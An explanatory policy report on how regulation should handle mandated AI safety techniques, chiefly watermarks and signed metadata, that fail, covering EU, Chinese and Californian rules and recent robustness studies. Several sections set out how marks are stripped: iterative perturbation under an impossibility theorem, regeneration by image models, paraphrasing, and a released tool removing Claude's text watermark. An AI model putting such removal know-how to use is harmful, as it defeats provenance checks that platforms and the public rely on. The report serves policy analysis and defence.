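# How regulation should treat mandated AI safety techniques that turn out not to work

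## What it means for a required safety technique to fail

A mandated safety technique is a specific safeguard that a law, or an instrument under it, requires or treats as the way to comply. Such rules have applied to cars and furniture for decades. They now also apply to generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), where the techniques include watermarks, signed records of a file's origin and prescribed tests. Lawmakers choose a technique based on the evidence they have at the time, and when the evidence changes, someone has to decide what happens to the rule.

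AI images offer an example. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide image generators to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. The Act names no method, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can voluntarily follow to show compliance, calls for both signed metadata, a tamper-evident record of origin that travels with the file, and an invisible watermark within the image. Four months later Lee and Cho (2026), in *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, tested eight watermark designs against ordinary AI edits, such as replacing an object or altering the style, that were not intended to remove the mark. With detectors set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked images, they could still detect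 seven of the designs in at least 98.6% of the edited images. They detected the eighth, Tree-Ring, in 63% to 80% of edited images, depending on the editing tool, and in 6% after five successive edits in a separate run.

If a company had chosen Tree-Ring, its images would carry a watermark that ordinary users would erase by accident. Whether the requirement has failed depends on how the law words the duty and on what the watermark is for.

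### Three ways to word the duty

Environmental regulators long relied on two kinds of rule, which told plants either which pollution controls to install or how far to cut emissions. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, credit both with getting managers to invest. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, describe a third kind, in which the law regulates the firm's own planning. A rule on the watermark could take any of these three forms.

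A design standard says which device or method a firm must use, for example that every AI-generated image must carry an imperceptible watermark. An Ohio bill that never passed came close to this, requiring a "distinctive watermark" on whatever a model produces. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) lists it among 43 US and EU bills and laws on AI content. An inspector can quickly check whether the mark is there. But the company using Tree-Ring complies in full, even after the test results come out. The fault lies in the rule, and the company has no legal reason to act on those results.

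An outcome-based standard, also called a performance standard, sets the result and leaves the method open. An invented example is a rule that a detector must recognise at least 95 in 100 of the provider's images after ordinary editing. Under that rule the Tree-Ring company is in breach, however carefully it embedded the mark, but it may switch to a better design without asking anyone. Real statutes tend to avoid numbers. The AI Act requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) requires the visible label that providers must offer their users to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Both laws add a feasibility qualifier, which limits the duty to what current technology allows. The qualifier would do little to protect the Tree-Ring company, because seven rival designs did better in the same test, though under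 the EU rule the company could still argue that the rivals cost too much.

A management-based rule requires the firm to write, follow and update its own safety plan, for example: *the provider must document how it marks its images, test the marks regularly and correct the shortcomings it finds*. Under this rule, a provider could use Tree-Ring without committing an offence, but not if it failed to test it or ignored the results. There is some evidence that such rules change behaviour. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007) reports that manufacturing plants under them cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and more often reduced pollution at its source. Monitoring is harder for an AI company than for a plant that can measure its own emissions, because the company has to find out what other people do to its images after release.

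Actual instruments mix the forms. The European Commission's Code prescribes a watermark, sets levels of robustness and reliability that the marking must reach, and requires testing before launch and regularly afterwards. Of the 43 documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied, 38 describe the acceptable mechanism broadly and five name a type, such as an imperceptible watermark. None uses the narrowest kind of design standard, which prescribes one particular technology. The researchers welcome this because they regard such narrow drafting as "brittle to future technological developments".

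### Five kinds of failure

People say that a safeguard "failed" about quite different events, and the difference affects what a regulator should do next.

A required technique may never have worked for some of the uses the law covers. A text watermark biases the model's choice among plausible next words, and a detector with a secret key later looks for that bias. If only one next word is plausible, there is no choice to bias. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) show that in a simple version of the scheme behind Google's text watermark, the detectable signal at each step is (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model would produce the same word. When a model recites a statute verbatim, C is close to 1 and the signal is close to 0, so a law requiring a watermark on recitations would fail from the day it took effect.

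Other techniques work in trials but not in use. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools and confirmed that 15 carried machine-readable signals of their origin. On 21 September 2026 they posted the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Most of the original signals were missing from the files the researchers could download, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools can read. This was a small test on a single day, so the figures are rough, but it shows that a signal present when a file is generated can be missing after the file passes through a platform.

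A technique can also become less effective as technology or opponents change. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes one way this happens. JPEG compression can do only limited damage to a watermark, whoever applies it, but an AI model that redraws the whole image does more damage as such models improve, even if the user's intentions and effort stay the same. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2024 watermark-removal contest used this kind of regeneration and preserved the quality of the images.

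Some techniques do their narrow job but cause more harm than good. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels on AI content lowered belief in true claims and raised belief in misleading AI content that had no label. Other studies in the same review found that labels help people resist misinformation, so the net effect of labelling is unsettled. Detection tools carry a similar risk. Delbianco and colleagues note that generic detectors of AI text, which look for a machine-like style instead of a watermark, make mistakes much more often on the writing of non-native English speakers. Requiring the use of such detectors could seriously harm the people they misjudge, even if they seemed fairly accurate on average.

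Finally, a technique may become redundant while still working as intended. The European Commission's Code requires two layers of marking for images only while no single technique can meet the Act's requirements alone. If a watermark one day met those requirements by itself, also requiring signed metadata would cost money and add little protection.

### Failure is relative to a purpose

Critics of watermarking can cite a 2024 theorem by Zhang and co-authors. As Delbianco and colleagues summarise it, any watermark can be removed by some efficient attacker while the content keeps its quality. The attacker needs one tool that makes small alterations and another that judges whether the altered version is still good. Repeatedly altering the content and keeping only the good versions eventually removes the mark. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not establish that deployed watermarks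 are useless. Delbianco and colleagues think the practical question is which evidence survives which changes, and at what error rates.

Engineers who build watermarks make a similar distinction. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind system that had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. It treats robustness to everyday use and security against malicious use as separate goals. The developers considered perfect security impossible and aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. A developer has an obvious interest in such a modest target, but independent researchers make the same distinction. *Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) treats separately the case of a user who asks an AI tool to brighten a photo and unintentionally damages the watermark. The European Commission's Code makes the distinction too. Signatories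 must ensure that their marks are robust to typical processing such as compression, cropping and screenshots, while for deliberate attacks the specific duty is to assess how well the marks resist.

A watermark that any determined forger can remove may still identify most of what people post without thinking about its origin. If a law aims to let platforms sort ordinary content, the theorem hardly matters, and Lee and Cho's results are encouraging for seven of the eight designs.

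If the law is meant to expose deliberate deception, the same watermark looks much worse, because the people it is most important to catch have the most reason to remove the mark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found tentative evidence of this. They searched the four platforms for topics such as war and floods and identified 43 deepfakes among the posts they annotated. Only 14 of these deepfakes carried a platform's AI label. Posts found through AI-related keywords were labelled far more often, and the researchers suggest this may be because creators who announce their use of AI are less likely to strip the signals. They could not confirm this, and a missing label does not necessarily mean a missing watermark. Still, a detector could find the watermark in most content overall but miss it in much of the most harmful content.

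Proof against a particular person is a third possible purpose, and a more demanding one. Delbianco and colleagues work out how editing dilutes a text watermark when the signal at each token (a word or piece of a word) depends on that token and the *h* tokens before it. If an editor replaces a share δ of the tokens at random, the fraction of the signal that survives is

ρ = (1 − δ)^(h+1).

Google's text watermark generally scores each token using that token and the four before it, so replacing one token in ten leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the signal. Because the detector cannot identify which positions survived, the length of text it needs for the same confidence grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the fraction of the signal that remains. The text must be about 2.9 times as long if an editor replaces one token in ten, and about 9.3 times as long if the editor replaces one in five. This simplified model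 assumes random substitutions by an editor who does not know the key, but it shows how one watermark can give strong evidence about a long report and almost none about a reworked paragraph. Even a clear positive result does not establish who submitted or edited the text. The watermark may well have failed for a teacher who wants to accuse a student, yet it may be adequate for a platform estimating how much of its text comes from one company's model.

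### What a regulator can do about it

Once a regulator knows which purpose a technique is failing, there are more options than scrapping the rule or leaving it alone.

- Keep the rule, if the failure concerns a purpose that the rule never had.
- Repair the technique. When Lee and Cho embedded the mark more strongly in two of their designs, marked and unmarked images became easier to tell apart after editing in every combination they tried. The images lost some fidelity in exchange.
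- Add a second layer. This is the reasoning behind the Code's pairing of signed metadata, which is easy to lose, with a watermark, which is harder to separate from the picture.
- Substitute another technique. The Code permits this if the company can prove that the replacement performs at least as well. A replacement detector must also recognise content that the company marked under the old system.
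- Suspend the duty, in whole or in part, until the evidence improves. The Code does something like this for text, where companies may restrict their less reliable watermark detectors to verified experts until better ones emerge.
- Repeal the duty.

How a technique fails narrows the choice of response. If platforms strip signed metadata, a better metadata format will not help much, and the platforms have to make the fix. If a mark becomes less effective over time, strengthening it delays the decline but does not stop it. Suspension suits a technique that may be doing harm, because it limits any damage while researchers find out. Repeal suits a technique that never worked or is no longer needed, but files with the old marks stay in circulation. The European Commission's Code partly addresses this by requiring a company that stops providing its own detector without a replacement to hand it to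 the authorities, so that they can still recognise older content.

A regulator choosing among these options can make two opposite errors. The first is to keep a useless rule, so that companies go on paying for it and the public goes on trusting a signal that means little. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, think that institutions lean this way because agreement on a rule is hard to reach and nobody is keen to reopen it. They want lawmakers to treat revision as a normal part of regulating a changing technology. The second error is to drop a useful rule, which can easily happen when regulators judge a technique by a purpose it was never meant to serve. If a legislature took the impossibility theorem as proof that watermarking is useless and repealed the duty, it would lose the means to recognise many images whose makers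 never tried to disguise them.

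## How current AI rules prescribe safety techniques

Rules about marking AI content specify the method in much more detail than rules about evaluations and filters. China prescribes the data field in which a provider must record that a file is AI-generated. California requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety plans. The EU's rules and California's separate law on marking fall between these two. The more of the method a rule specifies, the less a firm can do on its own when the method stops working.

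### China's labelling standard

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a binding national standard, GB 45438-2025, that sets out the technical details. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with three other agencies. Providers must attach one label that people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. The metadata label records that the content is AI-generated, which provider made it, and a reference number.

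The standard requires the characters of an image's visible label to be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, and a video's label to stay on screen for at least two seconds. The hidden label must go in a metadata field named "AIGC", with set entries for the producer and the reference number. The Measures encourage but do not require providers to add a watermark within the content.

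This is the strictest kind of design standard. A provider that fills in the field correctly has complied, even if the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Chinese regulators try to limit such losses by also regulating platforms and users. Platforms must check for the hidden label. If they find none, they must still flag a post when the uploader declares it AI-generated or when they detect other traces of AI. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or supply tools for doing so. But if the field itself turned out to be the problem, providers would have to keep filling it in until the authorities changed the standard.

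### The EU's marking duty and its Code

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or ...". It does not name a method. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost of implementation and "the generally acknowledged state of the art".

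The grace period for systems already on the market came from the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026), and ended on 2 December. Firms that publish deepfakes, unlike those that supply the generators, got no delay for their own duty to label them.

Within weeks, a developer, Guillaume Meyer, released a tool for removing the watermark from text written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which made the scope of the feasibility qualifier a practical question. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, Lilian Edwards (2026), an honorary professor at Glasgow University, asked whether Anthropic was breaching Article 50 by using a mark that anyone could strip. She concluded that it was not, as long as it had chosen a cautious solution, because the duty extends only as far as technology allows. Meyer was not breaching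 the Act either, since its marking duties fall on providers, not on makers of removal tools. This is one lawyer's reading, not a ruling, but the wording of the Article supports it. The Act has no equivalent to China's ban on supplying removal tools.

A provider that wants more certainty can follow the Code of Practice on marking, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have since judged the Code adequate. Signatories must follow the measures worded with "will", which regulators will monitor, while measures worded with "encouraged" or "may" are optional. However, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

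The Code specifies which types of technique providers must use. It requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, and generally also for audio, video and text inside containers such as PDFs. Free-form text, meaning plain characters that cannot carry metadata, needs only the watermark, and passages of up to 200 tokens need no mark. Providers may also keep logs of a system's output, or fingerprints that allow a later match, but only as a supplement to these marks. They must offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who use it very heavily if it is expensive to run.

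The Code is much looser on performance. The European Commission lists many edits that marks must withstand, including paraphrasing and printing followed by scanning, but sets no maximum error rate. Providers test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A regulator would therefore have to argue for a specific required level before showing that a watermark had fallen below it.

Each company's watermark currently needs that company's detector, so a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try several tools. Signatories must offer a way around this by 2 February 2027. They can open their detectors to queries through a common access method, put a public "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector, build a shared detector with other signatories, or find something comparable. As Freshfields notes, the March 2026 draft required a publicly readable watermark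 for audio, images and video, and the final version made this one option among several. Industry standards for watermark detection did not exist when the experts finished writing.

A metadata standard did exist, and on metadata the Code is more restrictive than it looks. IPTC (2026), a body that sets technical standards for the news media, points out that only C2PA meets the Code's description of signed metadata, although the Code never names it. C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from and how it has changed. If it turned out to have a serious flaw, signatories would in principle be free to replace it, but they would have no alternative ready.

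### What the providers did

By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed the Code. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Anthropic added a watermark to Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). When Claude chooses between words that would do equally well, a secret key now settles the choice in place of a random number. Facts and computer code leave fewer such choices, so they carry a weaker signal than ordinary prose. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, so a European rule now affects text written for users in Brazil or Japan.

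New Claude models have carried the mark since 2 August, and Anthropic has been adding it to older ones. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark may be unreliable in six older models when a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks its words. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata, but the text detector is open only to approved groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need it for their own compliance.

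OpenAI signed the same Code, but Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused on images and audio instead of text. This showed that two signatories could interpret their most urgent obligations differently, but not that either was in breach, because the grace period still covered older systems.

Some users objected to Anthropic's approach because Claude can watermark writing that it only edited. Edwards describes fiction writers who fear for their reputations. Anthropic replies that a light proofread changes so few words that the watermark may not be detectable, but it also warns that detecting a watermark does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Mistaking edited text for text Claude wrote is a drawback of the mandate even when the technique works as designed.

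### California's hidden marks

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, covers images, video and audio. It leaves out text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes. The Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August, the day the EU duty began.

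The Act calls a hidden mark a "latent disclosure" and names no technique for making one. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* gives the text as of 7 September 2026. The provider's own detection tool must be able to find the mark. The mark must be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards" and, like the visible label, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The mark must also convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, directly or through a link to a permanent web page.

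California's qualifier is narrower than the European one. Article 50(2) includes cost among its considerations, while the California Act allows for what is "reasonable" only in its list of the information a mark must carry. The only limit on its permanence requirement is technical feasibility. A provider that thought a sturdier watermark too expensive would therefore have a weaker excuse under California law than under EU law. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Only public lawyers such as the state attorney general can sue.

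Assembly Bill 853 also extended the duties beyond companies that make generators. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must detect provenance data and show people that it exists. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it out. This targets the kind of loss that Rijsbosch and colleagues found when they downloaded their own uploads. The protection covers only data that follows "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". C2PA metadata should qualify, but a company's proprietary watermark may not. From the same date, websites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer ones that fail to place hidden marks. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028.

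Legislators were already rewriting the Act when it took effect. As Morgan Lewis described it in early August, Senate Bill 1000 would extend the Act to generators with fewer than a million monthly users, remove the duty to offer a visible label, and replace the detection tool with one for verifying disclosures. Under an earlier version, according to a California Legislature analysis, hidden marks would also have to comply or interoperate with widely accepted industry standards. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026), senators took the bill up as an urgency measure, a type of California law that takes effect at once. The bill became law on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026). If the final text kept these provisions, companies had to offer the visible label for barely two months.

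### Evaluations and filters

The EU again pairs a broad duty with a voluntary code. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

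The safety chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists methods that signatories can choose from. Evaluations can include question sets, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. If a filter fails, the signatory can strengthen it or use other safeguards, but it must reassess the risk and report to the EU's AI Office.

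The signatories also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses at a July meeting, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). These clauses would let a provider consider relaxing its own standards if competitors were deploying unsafe models. The AI Office replied that a provider could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable evidence and procedures. A safeguard could therefore lapse even if no one had shown that it did not work.

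California's rule on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, is management-based. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its two main requirements are that large developers disclose their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). Since January 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations have had to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities and applies mitigations, but the statute does not require any particular test or filter. A developer that finds its evaluation method does not work can rewrite the framework, as long as it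 publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the developer also chooses the standard it is judged by. Two other California laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, may eventually bring in outside checks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, while AB 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, and the law will not bar unregistered auditors until then.

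New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, ended up similar to SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a very general outcome-based standard. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that moved it towards California's model of published safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

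Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals that were in circulation in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. A regulator that runs its own evaluations could drop one that didn't work without waiting for Congress to amend a statute.

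### What the drafts leave undefined

The vague wording of these laws is typical. Fábrega and colleagues studied 49 US and EU policy documents on AI content from January 2022 to January 2025, of which 43 were bills or laws. The other six included guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and a White House order that the government later revoked. The researchers found the documents by searching legislative trackers and official websites for terms such as "watermark", "provenance" and "deepfakes". Two of them sorted the contents by theme, with high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). Only seven of the 43 bills became law, and most of the rest died when a session ended. The results therefore reflect how legislators draft more than what firms must obey.

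Robustness was the only performance property that any of the legislative texts addressed. Just ten mentioned it, all in general terms. An Illinois bill, for instance, called for disclosures that were "permanent or unable to be easily removed". None of the ten specified which edits a mark had to survive. Engineers need to know this because one watermark may survive cropping but not compression, while another does the reverse, so neither is more robust overall.

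Six bills added a feasibility qualifier. Fábrega and colleagues have two objections to it. The first is that the duty keeps changing because what is feasible keeps changing. The second is that, if robustness conflicts with image quality, a literal reading could require a mark that covers the whole picture, since that is the most robust mark possible. They doubt that courts would read the words so literally, but they think the standard remains unclear. The first objection is less serious than it seems, because a duty that rises with the technology can outlast any one technique, provided that someone regularly states what it currently requires. The Commission's Code does this in part by listing the edits that count when judging robustness.

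Fourteen bills required hidden marks, but only two, both from California, mentioned detection. Read literally, the other twelve would accept a watermark that nobody could detect. Every bill that put the duty on providers covered all of a model's output, including answers too short or too constrained to hold a mark. The European Code avoids this problem with its 200-token threshold. Seven bills also banned removing disclosures, and six of those made no exception for accidental removal, so someone could have broken the law by compressing a photo.

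### Whether to mandate a technique early

The EU adopted its marking duty before anyone had a single technique with all four of the qualities in Article 50(2). In *The AI Act's AI Watermarking Requirement Is a Misstep*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, Lisinska and Castro called this a mistake and argued that the four qualities conflict. Making a watermark more robust usually means altering the content more. Developers who try different systems in search of a reliable one end up with marks that other systems cannot read. Ineffective marks could also confuse consumers and draw effort away from better ways of tackling misinformation. Lisinska and Castro wanted the AI Office to apply the duty only to types of media for which the technology was "provably secure and robust".

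An unnamed Commission official told a reporter that legislators had passed the obligations believing that "over time the technology will mature". Lisinska and Castro replied that nobody knows whether it will, and that watermarking might prove a dead end.

Their condition is too strict, however. The theorem by Zhang and co-authors rules out a watermark that is provably secure against everyone, so a legislature that waited for one would wait forever. A narrower version of the argument is more persuasive. Legislators could hold back the duty for text, where the signal is weakest, and impose it for images. California in effect did this. The EU included text, and its Code then made allowances for short passages and unreliable detectors.

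The best evidence for an early mandate comes from the adoption of watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues point out that AI companies have little commercial reason to mark their output. OpenAI developed a text watermark but decided not to release it, citing false positives, the risk of stigmatising non-native speakers and the ease of removal. Some observers suspect that it also feared losing customers, since 30% of surveyed users said they would give up ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. In September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of only three companies that had deployed imperceptible watermarks: Google, Meta and Amazon. Less than a year later, Anthropic was watermarking text and citing the AI Act as the reason.

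But this shows that a mandate can spread a technique, not that it can improve one. Anthropic adopted a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, one of a family of methods that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Anthropic's version has the same theoretical weaknesses that Lisinska and Castro worried about.

The same dispute has begun over audits. Xinhua reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's two audit laws because national and international AI standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, so the industry is divided on whether to wait. The Alliance wanted common standards first, which is an easier condition to meet than proof of security, but it gives firms that dislike a duty a reason to let the standards develop slowly.

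The first scheduled test of the official's expectation is on 2 February 2027, when signatories of the Code must make their watermark detectors interoperable. The experts set that deadline knowing that the necessary standards did not yet exist. If the signatories meet it, the mandate will have helped one of the four qualities, interoperability, to mature, though nobody has set a comparable deadline for robustness.

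## How well the prescribed AI techniques hold up

The Commission official hoped the technology would mature, and tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest it has done so only in part. Text watermarks remain weak on short passages and on code. Image marks and signed metadata do better, and many of their failures happen because companies never add them or platforms ignore them. Safety filters now refuse very few ordinary requests, but in November 2026 Anthropic judged its own filters too weak for its newest models.

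### Text watermarks

In a simple scheme from 2023 known as KGW, the previous token determines how the software splits the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, with a new split at every step. The software then raises the model's scores for the green tokens by a fixed amount, so the model picks them a little more often than it otherwise would. A reader notices nothing. A detector that holds the secret key can rebuild each list, count the green tokens and calculate how far the count lies above what chance would produce:

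z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 50 tokens should contain about 25 green ones. A detector with a threshold of z = 4, which unmarked text reaches by chance about once in 30,000 times, will flag the text only if at least 40 of the 50 tokens are green. In a text of 200 tokens, it needs 129 green ones, or just under two-thirds. A detector can therefore pick up a weaker bias toward green tokens in a longer text.

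SynthID-Text, the Google method that Anthropic adapted, can watermark text without changing the model's probabilities. It draws several candidate tokens, scores each using a secret key and the preceding tokens, and picks one through knockout rounds in which the higher score wins. The detector recomputes the scores and averages them, and the average is slightly higher for watermarked text.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two models that anyone can download. For each of 500 questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unmarked answer, and a second unmarked answer from a different random seed. Watermarking affected prose quality no more than changing the seed did. The test therefore gives little support to users who feared that watermarking would spoil Claude's writing.

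The detection results were less encouraging. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did little better than guessing. The chance that a marked sample would score higher than an unmarked one was 0.55 for one model and 0.57 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the mark. This watermark never worked on code because the model has too little choice between next words, which is also why it fails on recited statutes.

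These figures describe the published method. Nobody outside Anthropic or Google can repeat the test on Claude or Gemini, because neither company releases matched answers with and without the watermark or publishes its exact watermark settings. Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and found no difference, but it ran that test itself and published only totals. The test also did not measure how much text the detector misses.

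The worst results come from *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026), a study of watermarks as courtroom evidence. Tamim and Khan tested KGW, SynthID-Text and Unigram, a scheme that keeps the same green list throughout. For each scheme, they generated 30 marked texts of 50 tokens from 15 prompts. Before any editing, the detectors recognised nine of the 30 KGW texts, five of the Unigram texts and six of the SynthID texts. They then had a small AI model, the same one that had written the KGW and Unigram texts, paraphrase the texts, and kept only versions that stayed close to the original meaning. Of the 846 paraphrases they kept, 200 came from texts that the detectors had recognised before editing, and the mark survived in one of those 200.

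Tamim and Khan judged the three schemes by the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. The criteria are whether a method is testable, has passed peer review, has a known error rate, follows controlling standards and is generally accepted. All three schemes met the first two criteria and failed the next two. They partly met the last, because researchers accept them but forensic examiners do not yet. The SynthID detector also flagged ten of 184 paraphrased human texts as AI-generated, including a standard typing-test sentence. Moving its threshold by 10% changed 94% of its verdicts.

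The study is too small to support a general verdict on text watermarks, because its 200 paraphrases come from only 20 recognised texts. More importantly, a text of 50 tokens is a few dozen words, a quarter of the length at which the European Commission's Code starts to require a mark. The KGW arithmetic shows how hard detection is at that length even before any editing. Tamim and Khan also used the open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the one Google runs.

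Other tests of SynthID-Text give very different numbers. Tamim and Khan cite a 2025 benchmark by Liang and co-authors in which the detector caught 99.8% of unedited marked texts, compared with 20% in their own test and 39% at 200 tokens in one by Nemecek and colleagues. The three teams used different models, settings and error thresholds, so no single detection rate describes the method. In the Liang benchmark, the rate fell to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A firm that relied only on the 99.8% figure would greatly overestimate how often the detector catches paraphrased or translated texts.

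Rewording is the kind of everyday change that a mark on prose will meet, so these results matter beyond the courtroom. But a mark that cannot convict anyone can still help with estimates. Tamim and Khan say themselves that their standard may be the wrong one for filtering content on platforms or tracking where it comes from. Suppose a platform checks passages of 200 tokens with a detector that has the error rates Nemecek and colleagues measured. If it flags a share f of all passages, the share that carries the mark is

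p = (f − 0.01) / (0.39 − 0.01).

If a detector catches 39% of watermarked passages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, a platform that flags 8.6% of its passages can estimate that 20% are watermarked. About one flagged passage in eleven would have no watermark, which is far too many for accusing individual writers. The estimate holds only if both rates stay the same. If users start paraphrasing more, the detector will catch less than 39% and the platform will underestimate the total.

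Accuracy may also vary with language. Nemecek and colleagues report that evaluations in 11 languages found uneven quality and detectability, and that no company has published such figures for its own product. The bias against non-native English writers occurs in detectors that judge style, so it does not necessarily apply to watermark detectors.

### Marks and signed metadata on images, audio and video

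Signed metadata records a file's origin without relying on a statistical signal that could be diluted. Under the C2PA standard, the software that makes or edits a file attaches this record, called a manifest, and signs it cryptographically. The manifest contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A checking tool verifies the signature, confirms that the signer is on a trusted list, and compares the stored hash with a fresh one. If the hashes match, the file has not changed since it was signed. The signature identifies the signer but does not show that the content is truthful.

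Signed metadata is easily lost, so the Commission's Code pairs it with a watermark, which can carry a reference number that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), examined what a checker could conclude after different attacks and errors from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, which are codes that let a tool match a file against a database of known ones. It found 60 possible combinations of results. Only 20 of them would let a checker say with high confidence that the file was the one its maker had signed, and all 20 depend on a matching C2PA hash.

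If a platform strips the manifest and compresses the picture, the watermark may still lead a checker to the stored manifest, but the picture will no longer match the manifest's hashes. The checker can then tell where the picture probably came from but can't verify its contents. Young and colleagues would give such low-confidence results to forensic investigators rather than the general public. The watermark therefore preserves some evidence, but for many shared pictures that evidence will be weaker than what the manifest provided.

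Microsoft helped found the C2PA coalition, so it has a reason to favour a design centred on C2PA. Nevertheless, Microsoft says in its report that no foolproof method exists and that California's demand for near-permanent marks goes beyond what is technically feasible. Even novices can remove visible marks, and researchers have stripped hidden ones from both images and audio. These results concern deliberate removal, whereas Lee and Cho tested ordinary AI edits.

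Some uses are beyond what the techniques can do. Robust watermarks for pure black-and-white images do not yet exist. Cameras and recorders that work offline cannot give high-confidence results without built-in secure hardware, because an attacker who controls an ordinary device may be able to make it sign false records. Generators that run in a data centre do not have this problem, so the marking duty on AI providers has a stronger technical basis than the coming duty on camera makers.

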